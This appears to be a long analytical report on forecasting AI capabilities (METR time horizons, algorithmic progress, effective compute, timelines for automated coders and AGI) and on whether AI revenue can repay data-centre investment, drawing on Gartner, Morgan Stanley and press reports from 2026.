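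Some estimates include post-training, the additional training and tooling that turn a raw language model into a useful product. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year from pre-training alone and more than thirtyfold with post-training. The second figure is based on a short record, because nearly all of the post-training improvements behind it date from 2022 and 2023. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate algorithmic progress as the part of the growth in METR's time horizons that compute doesn't explain.

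The highest estimates, 16 to 60 times a year, come from Aaron Scher's 2025 work on catch-up, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because later developers can copy methods and train on stronger models' answers.

| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, reported by Genewein and colleagues | 3 times | Less compute to match AlexNet |
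| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times (95% interval: 2 to 37) | Growth in time horizon not explained by training compute |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reported by Genewein and colleagues | 6 times | Less compute for the same level across many tests |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | About 7 times, by division | Pre-training and post-training together |
| Scher | 16 to 60 times | Less compute for later models to catch up |

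A higher estimate of algorithmic progress doesn't by itself bring forward the forecast date of a capability. METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute in the largest training runs grew about 4.5 times a year. Estimates that algorithms improved 3 times a year and 60 times a year fit this record equally well. At 3 times a year, effective compute grew 13.5 times a year, and each doubling of the time horizon required a 4.6-fold increase in effective compute. At 60 times a year, effective compute grew 270 times a year, and each doubling required a 26-fold increase.

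The two cases give different forecasts once the supply of chips changes. If physical compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the time horizon would double every 17 months in the first case and every 10 months in the second. Someone who believes in fast algorithmic progress should therefore worry less about chip shortages. An analyst should also take the efficiency estimate and the returns to effective compute from the same source, because combining the figure of 60 times a year with the lower estimate of effective compute needed per doubling would predict much faster growth than anyone has observed.

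But algorithms may not keep improving as fast without more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some innovations help large models much more than small ones. Two of these could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. The evidence is partly extrapolated, but it implies that if compute grew more slowly, measured algorithmic progress would slow too.

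### What effective compute buys

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the returns to compute using two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in size. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute. Ten times as much compute gave about 2.8 times the time horizon. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data.

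At that slope, extending the time horizon from 16 hours to 167 hours (a working month) would take about 175 times as much effective compute. That increase would take 2.2 years if effective compute grew 10-fold a year and 1.5 years if it grew 30-fold. But the evidence comes from only two model families, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models, so the requirement could be higher.

If two forecasters expect the same progress but measure it on different scales, one can report steady progress and the other exponential progress. The AI Futures Project's model uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score across many tests. The project assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. With effective compute growing exponentially, the index rises in a straight line, at about 15 points a year in August 2026. A time horizon that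 rises with a fixed power of effective compute grows exponentially over the same period.

Forecasters disagree about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. A worker who can handle a one-year project can probably handle a two-year one, so each further doubling might take less additional skill. The AI Futures Project says opinions on this differ strongly and can lead to vastly different predictions.

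There is no trend to extrapolate for general intelligence. In its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI argues that forecasters can use scaling to predict progress on tests where models are already improving, but not to predict when AI will be able to do every cognitive task as well as a skilled person. Existing tests may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and some tasks had shown little improvement with scale when the report came out.

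### From 16 hours to a working month

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it put the model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. Extrapolating from there takes one formula:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(167 / 16) = doubling time × 3.4

| Doubling time | Basis | Time to 167 hours | Date, counting from the model's release in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2024 | 300 days | February 2027 |
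| 4 months | More recent estimates of the pace | 13–14 months | May 2027 |
| 207 days | Roughly the pace of 2019–2025 | 700 days | March 2028 |

The three dates are 13 months apart, although all come from METR's measurements and assume exponential growth. They are dates for a model that fails half the time on month-long software tasks, so a date for 80% success would be later.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, because too few were long enough to show where models that capable start failing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR normally sets a task's length by timing several software engineers and averaging their successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid timings and used a length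 assigned by an expert instead.

Nguyen and Fithian also find that equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time people take. They don't dispute that measured time horizons have grown exponentially, but extrapolating to 167 hours assumes that the relationship continues well beyond the tasks used to establish it.

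Errors in the human timings affect the level of the time horizon more than its growth. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of those timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the extrapolation by three and a half to eight months, depending on the doubling time. METR may also have assigned stronger engineers to the harder tasks. That bias could change the trend itself, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it without more data.

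METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

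Results from inside AI companies suggest a larger gap. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real work than on METR's tasks. At 80% success, the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. Naam attributes this partly to researchers building tests from tasks with a clear right answer, which are the only ones a computer can mark. If that is correct, an AI could reach a time horizon of one working month on METR's chart while needing frequent help with an ordinary week's work.

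### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, connect investment plans to capability dates. In their model, developers use some compute to train models and some to run experiments that improve algorithms. More training compute raises capability directly, and more experiments make later training more efficient. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the growth of time horizons is proportional to it:

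future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

These growth rates are on a logarithmic scale, so halving a rate of 4 times a year gives 2 times a year. Halving the rate would also lengthen a seven-month doubling time to 14 months, and the working-month milestone would arrive after 1,400 days instead of 700.

The compute spending that OpenAI was projecting in 2025 implies that compute will grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Applied to this projection, the formula gives 2033 as the date of a one-month time horizon at 50% success, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% success, the delay is longer, at seven years, because the 80% time horizon is shorter to begin with and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

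The 2033 date is outdated because Whitfill and colleagues started from the seven-month trend, and time horizons have grown faster since. OpenAI has also raised its spending plans, but a higher total would shorten the delay only if it kept compute growing quickly after 2028. An analyst updating the result therefore needs the year-by-year plan.

The length of the delay also depends on other assumptions. Returns to compute may diminish as models grow, as the flattening for the largest models suggests. If they do, a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the forecasting model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts the growth of time horizons by 45%, compared with 50% without them.

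Most importantly, the model assumes that compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, so AI can't speed up that progress by doing researchers' work. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips.

### When AI helps to build AI

The best evidence on that assumption comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data for 11 weeks in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration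 to the use of AI, but it considers that figure very uncertain.

If this is right, capability growth isn't simply proportional to compute growth, whereas in the model by Whitfill and colleagues it is. But there are reasons for caution. METR's own range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

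Individual productivity is a poor substitute for such measurements. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence and notes that faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. For example, some work has to wait for experiments to finish.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If progress stayed at twice its previous speed, reaching any given capability would take half as long. If better models kept increasing the speed-up, it would take even less time. Genewein and colleagues describe how this feedback loop could in theory make growth accelerate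 without limit, but they expect physical and economic limits to turn it into an S-curve at some unknown point. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this conclusion.

The AI Futures Project uses this kind of speed-up to forecast its Automated Coder milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It calls the speed-up AI gives engineers "coding uplift" and, in the simplest version of its method, assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated in August 2026 that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone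 would arrive in about May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of today's uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of an earlier METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Starting there would move the date to spring 2030. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4, and after the forecasters correct for one unusually strong model, the survey results over time imply a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Those figures would give June 2027. The forecasters suspect employees overestimate the uplift, but this would distort the doubling time only if the bias had grown considerably. Kokotajlo uses five months partly because other researchers he respects think the doubling time is longer.

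### Disagreement over inputs and over the model

Two capability forecasts may differ because the forecasters put different numbers into the same model, or because one of them doesn't believe the model. A comparison by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, distinguishes between these two causes.

In May 2023, Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, an interactive model that uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. It then projects when developers will have that much compute, given growth in spending and improvements in hardware and algorithms. In 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions) and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. About two-thirds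 of the experts specialised in AI or in existential risk generally. Some of the tournament's questions matched inputs to Epoch AI's model, so Hadshar and FRI put the answers into it.

| | Epoch AI's default | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress per year | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
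| Yearly growth in that spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median year for transformative AI, from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050, from the model | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070, from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2070, as stated by the forecasters | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Growth in spending made the biggest difference to the model's results, followed closely by algorithmic progress. The top of the tournament's range for spending growth is below the bottom of Epoch AI's. Some tournament teams thought that the cost of the largest runs had stalled at around $10 million or that technology companies were about to cut back. Part of the difference may be because Epoch AI used research that appeared after the tournament closed in October 2022. The tournament's questions also didn't match the model's inputs perfectly, since the one on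 algorithms, for instance, was about image recognition.

But the different inputs for spending and algorithms explain only a small part of the disagreement. Replacing Epoch AI's inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the probability by 2070 from 76% to 53%. The superforecasters' own answer was 3.75%, another 49 percentage points lower. For the experts, the inputs account for 11 points of the gap, and 49 points remain.

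A forecaster who partly believes a model should give an answer somewhere between the model's result and what she would expect if the model were wrong. Suppose the superforecasters thought transformative AI by 2070 was impossible unless the Direct Approach was right. Their 3.75% forecast would then imply that they gave the model about a 7% chance of being right, since 7% of the model's 53% is about 3.75%. The same calculation gives 25% for the experts. These are upper limits, because if transformative AI could arrive by 2070 even with the model wrong, the same forecasts would imply less confidence in the model.

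Distrust of the model accounts for only part of the remaining 49 points. Hadshar and FRI could replace only some of the inputs and kept Epoch AI's defaults for the rest, so the forecasters might also have disagreed with those defaults. The survey question also set a demanding threshold for transformative AI: a year in which world economic output is more than 15% above its previous peak. The Direct Approach derives its dates from the compute needed to train such an AI, so a forecaster could expect the training to succeed before 2070 but the economic growth to come later or never.

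Epoch AI didn't fully endorse the model's results either. It said they showed what well-informed extrapolation would predict, not its authors' overall view.

*AI Timelines*, a written debate from 2023, shows both kinds of disagreement among three people who knew the models well. Habryka asked Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively. Kokotajlo and Cotra both relied on models that forecast AI from compute, but Kokotajlo thought the necessary training compute was several orders of magnitude lower than Cotra did. He expected developers could train mostly on short tasks and add a small amount of training on long ones.

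Erdil gave a 50% chance that such a model captured most of what mattered. He said he would have agreed with Cotra if he had been sure of it. He expected much longer timelines if the model was wrong, because he saw no other clear path to such AI. Better estimates of chip production or training costs would therefore have done little to bring his forecast closer to Cotra's, while evidence about whether scaling was enough would have done more. All three said they would expect shorter timelines if AI got much better at transferring skills, for example by learning one type of video game and then quickly picking up another.

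### Which capability, and by when

The most prominent current forecasts predict dates for different milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the group reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again. It had also compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

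The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a standing panel about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The public forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions about a "weakly general" AI, which must pass a fixed set of tests, and a stronger system, which must also pass a robotics test.

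| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | None clearly stated |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | None clearly stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI, including robotics | October 2032 | None |
| FRI's superforecasters, June 2026 | Better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
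| FRI's experts, June 2026 | Same | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |

The forecast dates depend on their conditions. The FRI panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, and its median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives by 2100. The overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%, and the unconditional median is later than 2050. Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, a later arrival wouldn't prove those forecasts wrong. A planner who wants a likely date has to add her own estimate of such delays.

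The gap of about 20 years between the AI Futures Project and FRI isn't a direct contradiction, because a company could have an Automated Coder long before AI outperforms top professionals in law, medicine and every other office job. The AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI is closer to FRI's milestone. It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is, if anything, harder to reach than FRI's milestone. According to a reader's comment on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's August forecast, Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is less than two and a half years away, or before early 2029. That is still about 20 years before the FRI medians, so the different definitions don't explain the gap between Kokotajlo and the panel, though the condition of maximum speed may explain some of it.

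Thresholds can matter just as much within a single survey. Grace and colleagues' survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, but its median for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, according to Sarma and colleagues. They add that rewording a question about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A date from such a survey is therefore of little use without the exact question.

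Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, use the same model and forecast the same milestones, so definitions and conditions don't explain why their forecasts differ. Part of the difference comes from the settings each of them chooses in the model. But according to the AI Futures Project, the biggest source of the difference in their overall dates for the Automated Coder is probably intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead there in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland feels that it will take longer. When a reader pointed out in August that their forecasts had not converged, the group agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

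## Why capability forecasts and revenue forecasts part

Two forecasters who expect the same model in the same year can still disagree about how much money it will earn. A capability forecast estimates when a model will be able to do a task. A revenue forecast also estimates how many people and firms will use the model for that task, how often, at what price, and which companies will receive the money. Any of these factors can keep revenue low, so weak revenue is poor evidence that capability has stalled. In SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026), the analyst Dave Vellante argues that AI can transform technology and still produce a bubble if companies add capacity faster than customers start paying for it.

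### From a capable model to a paying customer

A model may do a type of work well but affect only a small share of all work. A model that writes fluent marketing copy can do much of a copywriter's job, but copywriters are only about 0.17% of the US workforce, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

AI also has to be cheaper than a person once all the costs are included. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated in July 2026 that an average AI call saves about $55 of labour and that agents complete a business task for $2 to $5, according to 费, in *怎么看待AI大回调，大摩120页研报深度解读*. Those figures imply a more than tenfold return and quick adoption, but people often have to check the results, which reduces the saving. Suppose a task costs $55 by hand and $5 with AI, checking costs $20, and one result in five has to be redone by hand. The average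 cost with AI is then $5 + $20 + $11 = $36, and the saving falls from $50 to $19. Two forecasters who agree that the model succeeds 80% of the time can therefore expect very different adoption if only one includes the cost of checking.

Before a company saves anything, it has to connect the model to its data and change how its staff work. The research firm Gartner (2026) said in January that adoption depends on whether staff and processes are ready, as well as on money. In May, it reported that companies favoured small projects with modest efficiency gains, which made it hard for their IT chiefs to prove that AI was worth its cost. Gartner expected spending to pick up during 2026. Regulation can slow the adoption of even a very capable system. AI Frontiers says that AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it still needs an approved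 device, an insurer that will pay for the scan, and clarity about who is liable for a missed tumour.

Falling prices help adoption but can reduce revenue. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Morgan Stanley estimates that data centres with Nvidia's Blackwell chips keep about 58% of their token revenue as profit, rising to 80% with the next generation (Rubin) and 90% with the one after (Feynman). 费 reports that this would let cloud companies cut prices by about 75% without lowering their margins. Morgan Stanley's figures imply that a cut that large needs the Feynman chips, since Rubin would allow a cut of only about 50%. The bank expects cheaper computing to increase total use, but after a 75% price cut, customers would have to buy four times as many tokens to keep revenue level.

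Finally, several companies may share one customer's payment. 李's *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?* reports Morgan Stanley's estimates for a gigawatt of capacity under three business models. Return on invested capital (ROIC) is a year's after-tax operating profit divided by the money invested.

| Business model | Yearly revenue per gigawatt | ROIC |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company rents out its chips | $23 billion | 31% |
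| Developer sells access to its model, using its own chips | $30.4 billion | 46% |
| Developer sells access to its model, using rented chips | $40.5 billion | 25% |

The developer with rented chips has the highest revenue but pays much of it out as rent. If it pays the $23 billion in the first row, adding the two companies' revenues gives $63.5 billion, although customers paid only $40.5 billion. Industry totals that include both cloud companies and developers can overstate demand by counting this rent twice.

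### What adoption figures measure

The number of users is a poor guide to revenue because many users pay nothing. John Lovelock, Gartner's chief forecaster, told CNBC that AI providers give away a lot of their processing power in free versions, as Asianet Newsable reported in October 2026. This free use still adds to the providers' electricity bills.

The US Census Bureau's business survey is a better source than most on how many firms use AI, because the Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms of all sizes the same question. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. The question is about whether a firm uses AI, so a company where one person drafts emails with it counts the same as one that runs its customer service on it. AI Frontiers cites Census Bureau data showing use below 10% in most sectors.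 An older wording of the question, which covered only AI used in producing goods or services, may explain the lower figure.

Depth of use is harder to measure. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a self-reported survey, found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Morgan Stanley found more progress in the S&P 500, where about 25% of companies could quantify their gains from generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, up from 14% a year earlier, according to 李. Both results can be right, because companies may be getting better at measuring gains they already had, but neither shows how large the gains are.

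Barclays analysts estimate that businesses spend just 5% of their IT budgets on AI, according to ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*. They think high memory prices explain server makers' strong sales better than a shift to AI does.

"AI spending" can also include both what customers pay for AI and what companies pay to build it. In November 2026, Gartner forecast worldwide AI spending of $4.05 trillion for 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner*. About $2.4 trillion of this is infrastructure, which is the cost that AI revenue is supposed to repay. Software and services make up another $1.4 trillion, and generative AI models only $51 billion. An investor who mistook the $4.05 trillion for revenue would conclude that the industry could repay its data centres within a few years.

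Market categories can also understate how much AI developers earn. Business News This Week's *Gartner Forecasts Worldwide AI Platforms and Models Market to Grow 63 percent* (2026) reports that Gartner expects spending on foundation models to be $23.4 billion in 2026. Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable. Gartner must be counting much of what developers sell, perhaps including subscriptions and coding tools, in other categories.

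Developers' own revenue usually reaches the public as a run rate, a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion is equivalent to $67 billion a year, which fits ITPro's report that its run rate passed $65 billion over the summer. ITPro also reports that Reuters expects the run rate to top $100 billion by the end of 2026. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 140% to 45%, but another quarter at 45% would bring its run rate to about $97 billion.

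OpenAI's figures are less consistent. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue close to $70 billion. In October, ITPro reported that the company was on track for $50 billion, $20 billion behind earlier estimates. Both figures are higher than the $36 billion in OpenAI's July presentation, but that was for all of 2026, and a fast-growing company's run rate in autumn is well above its revenue for the year. All of these numbers come from press reports, none of which attributes them to audited accounts.

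### The revenue needed to repay an investment

An investor can start from the price of an asset and work out how much it has to earn. If the asset costs K, lasts n years and has to return r a year, the calculation is the same as for a mortgage with equal payments:

cash needed per year = K × r / [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ]

Cash here means what is left of revenue after running costs and taxes, so a second step gives the revenue:

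revenue needed per year = cash needed per year / share of revenue left

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres that last six years, wants a 12% return and keeps 60% of its revenue after running costs and taxes. It needs $24.3 billion of cash a year, which requires $40.5 billion of annual revenue. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cash needed per year | Revenue needed per year |
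|---|---|---|
| Original example | $24.3 billion | $40.5 billion |
| Equipment lasts four years | $32.9 billion | $54.9 billion |
| Investor wants 30% | $37.8 billion | $63.1 billion |
| Only 40% of revenue is left | $24.3 billion | $60.8 billion |
| Equipment stands idle for the first of its six years | $31.1 billion | $51.8 billion |
| Revenue falls 20% each year | $36.9 billion in the first year | $61.5 billion in the first year |

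Falling prices matter almost as much as raising the required return from 12% to 30%, so a forecaster who expects each new generation of chips to make computing much cheaper should not assume that older chips will keep earning the same rent.

These are revenues for the owner of the data centres. If developers and software companies keep half of what customers pay, customers in the original example have to spend $81 billion a year.

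### Gartner's shortfall

Gartner published a calculation of this kind for the whole industry on 14 October 2026 (ITmedia, *「AI特化“ネオクラウド”の8割が消える」*). It estimated that AI data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return on invested capital (IT-Online, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, 2026). Gartner expects consumers and companies to provide no more than $3.6 trillion. If spending continues at its current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030, and owners would not reach the 12% return before the end of 2032.

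Both revenue figures are totals for several years. The capital spending behind them is $7.5 trillion for 2025 to 2030, according to UA.News' *Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion AI investment gap by 2030*, which relays a report in Fortune. UA.News also puts revenue from AI software, services and consumer products at $4.4 trillion by 2030, with up to 30% of it paying for data centres and chips. That would be at most about $1.3 trillion, well below the $3.6 trillion. IT-Online quotes Gartner as expecting less than half of AI revenue to go to providers that own a lot of infrastructure, because most AI developers rent. It is unclear whether the rent they pay counts towards the owners' revenue. It is therefore safest to treat the $3.6 trillion as an upper limit, as Gartner does.

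Gartner's announcement doesn't include how long the equipment lasts or how much revenue is left after costs. The formula shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose capital spending is $0.5 trillion in 2025 and $1 trillion in 2026, then rises evenly to $1.8 trillion in 2030, which adds up to Gartner's $7.5 trillion. Suppose also that each year's equipment starts earning the following year and has to return 12%.

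| Life of the assets | Share of revenue left | Revenue needed by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 60% | $7.7 trillion |
| Six years | 60% | $5.9 trillion |
| Six years | 80% | $4.4 trillion |
| Six years for chips, twenty for buildings and power equipment (40% of the cost) | 80% | $3.6 trillion |

Gartner's $8.5 trillion requirement is plausible if equipment wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. With the longest asset lives and the higher margin, it falls to the $3.6 trillion Gartner expects customers to spend, and the shortfall disappears. The owners would still have to receive all of that spending and keep earning well past 2030. The size of the gap therefore depends as much on asset lives and margins as on demand for AI.

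ITPro reports an older estimate from the consultancy Bain & Company that the AI industry needs to be "worth" $6 trillion within a few years to pay for the investment, including $4 trillion from entirely new applications and services. An analyst can't compare this with Gartner's figures without knowing whether "worth" means yearly revenue, total revenue or market value.

### Morgan Stanley's high returns

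In November 2026, after technology shares fell sharply, Morgan Stanley kept its forecast that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) will spend $1.6 trillion in 2028 and $1.8 trillion in 2029. The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley retains USD 3.4 trillion AI spending forecast* reports that the bank estimates a return on invested capital of more than 30%. The bank now expects 20% of the data-centre capacity it had projected for 2028 to arrive in 2029 instead, because newly elected state governments, particularly in Texas and Ohio, may set new requirements for developers. It treats this as a delay that could help balance supply and demand. But if companies have already bought the chips, leaving them idle during the delay reduces the companies' returns.

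The bank has calculated returns in two ways. One estimates the return on a single gigawatt from hourly rental prices, the share of time chips are in use, depreciation and energy costs. Asianet Newsable's *AMZN, GOOGL, MSFT AI Capex Plans* reports that in July this method gave a return of 25% to 40% for renting out chips.

The other measure covers whole companies. It divides the growth in after-tax operating profit over three years by the additional investment, with a one-year lag, according to Business Today's *AI spending is surging, but when does it create value?*. For Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle combined, the result peaked at nearly 40% in early 2026. Morgan Stanley expects it to fall to about 23% in the third quarter of 2027 and recover to about 35% by 2030, staying well above the companies' 8% cost of capital throughout. Their combined free cash flow (the cash left after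 investment) is forecast to fall to about −$265 billion in 2027, then recover to nearly $505 billion by 2030.

The method for whole companies attributes all profit growth to the new investment, including growth from advertising or online shopping that might have happened without AI. Gartner's method probably undercounts AI's contribution, because if AI helps Google sell more search advertising, the extra income may never appear as AI revenue.

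| | Gartner | Morgan Stanley |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | All owners of AI data centres | The largest technology companies |
| Income | AI revenue attributable to data centres | Sales per gigawatt, or profit growth of the whole company |
| Demand | Capacity already exceeds it | It far exceeds supply |
| Newer chips | Replace current ones before most providers recover their cost | Cut costs, so that prices can fall without hurting margins |
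| Return for comparison | 12% required | 8% cost of capital |

The two firms may be close to agreement on what a data centre has to earn. In the second business model above, a profit of $17.9 billion is a 46% return, which implies that a gigawatt costs about $39 billion. A rented gigawatt earns $23 billion in revenue, or 59 cents a year for every dollar invested. If all the equipment in the spending path used earlier earned revenue at that rate, its owners would collect about $8.6 trillion by the end of 2030. Gartner says they need almost exactly that much but expects them to get less than half of it.

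The main question is whether enough customers will pay current prices for all the planned capacity, which a calculation for one gigawatt can't show. Morgan Stanley expects the four largest cloud companies to grow from 36 GW in 2025 to 144 GW in 2028. Renting out the additional 108 GW at $23 billion per gigawatt would bring in about $2.5 trillion a year. The bank forecasts that businesses will spend about $812 billion on AI in 2027, assuming that AI spreads along the same curve as cloud computing did. Unless consumers, the cloud companies' own products and very fast growth in 2028 provide the rest, some of the capacity will stand idle or rents will fall.

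The chip assumptions also conflict less than they seem to. A company that buys the newest chips can lower its prices and keep its margin, but rivals with older chips have to match those prices without the lower costs. So the same technical progress can lead to Morgan Stanley's high returns for some owners and Gartner's write-downs for others.

Neoclouds, cloud companies built specifically for AI, are the most exposed because they have no large older business to support them. In June, Gartner expected them to win 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion. In October, it predicted that more than 80% of them would stop operating independently by then. Both forecasts could be right if a few survivors take most of the business. The chief executive of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, replied that the market was acting "irrationally" and that the company's backlog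 of orders more than covered its debts, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble*. A backlog is better evidence of demand than a forecast, but its reliability depends on the customers who signed the contracts.

If rents for older chips held up as supply grew, the case for long asset lives would be stronger. Falling rents or idle data centres would support Gartner's view, even if models kept improving.

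### How much AI adds to economic growth

Economists disagree even more about output than analysts do about revenue. AI Frontiers collects forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. It mainly compares Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who expects a 0.71% gain in US productivity over ten years, with Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, whose scenarios reach 18% growth a year. AI Frontiers calls this a 25-fold difference, but Acemoglu's figure is a ten-year total, or about 0.07% a year, which makes the difference about 250-fold.

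Acemoglu's estimate is low because he expects AI to affect only about 5% of output, even under optimistic assumptions. He separates easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class. His 0.71% estimate implies an average saving of about 14% on that 5%. Even if AI did the affected tasks for free, productivity would rise by only about 5%, so his disagreement with Korinek is mostly about the share of tasks AI will affect.

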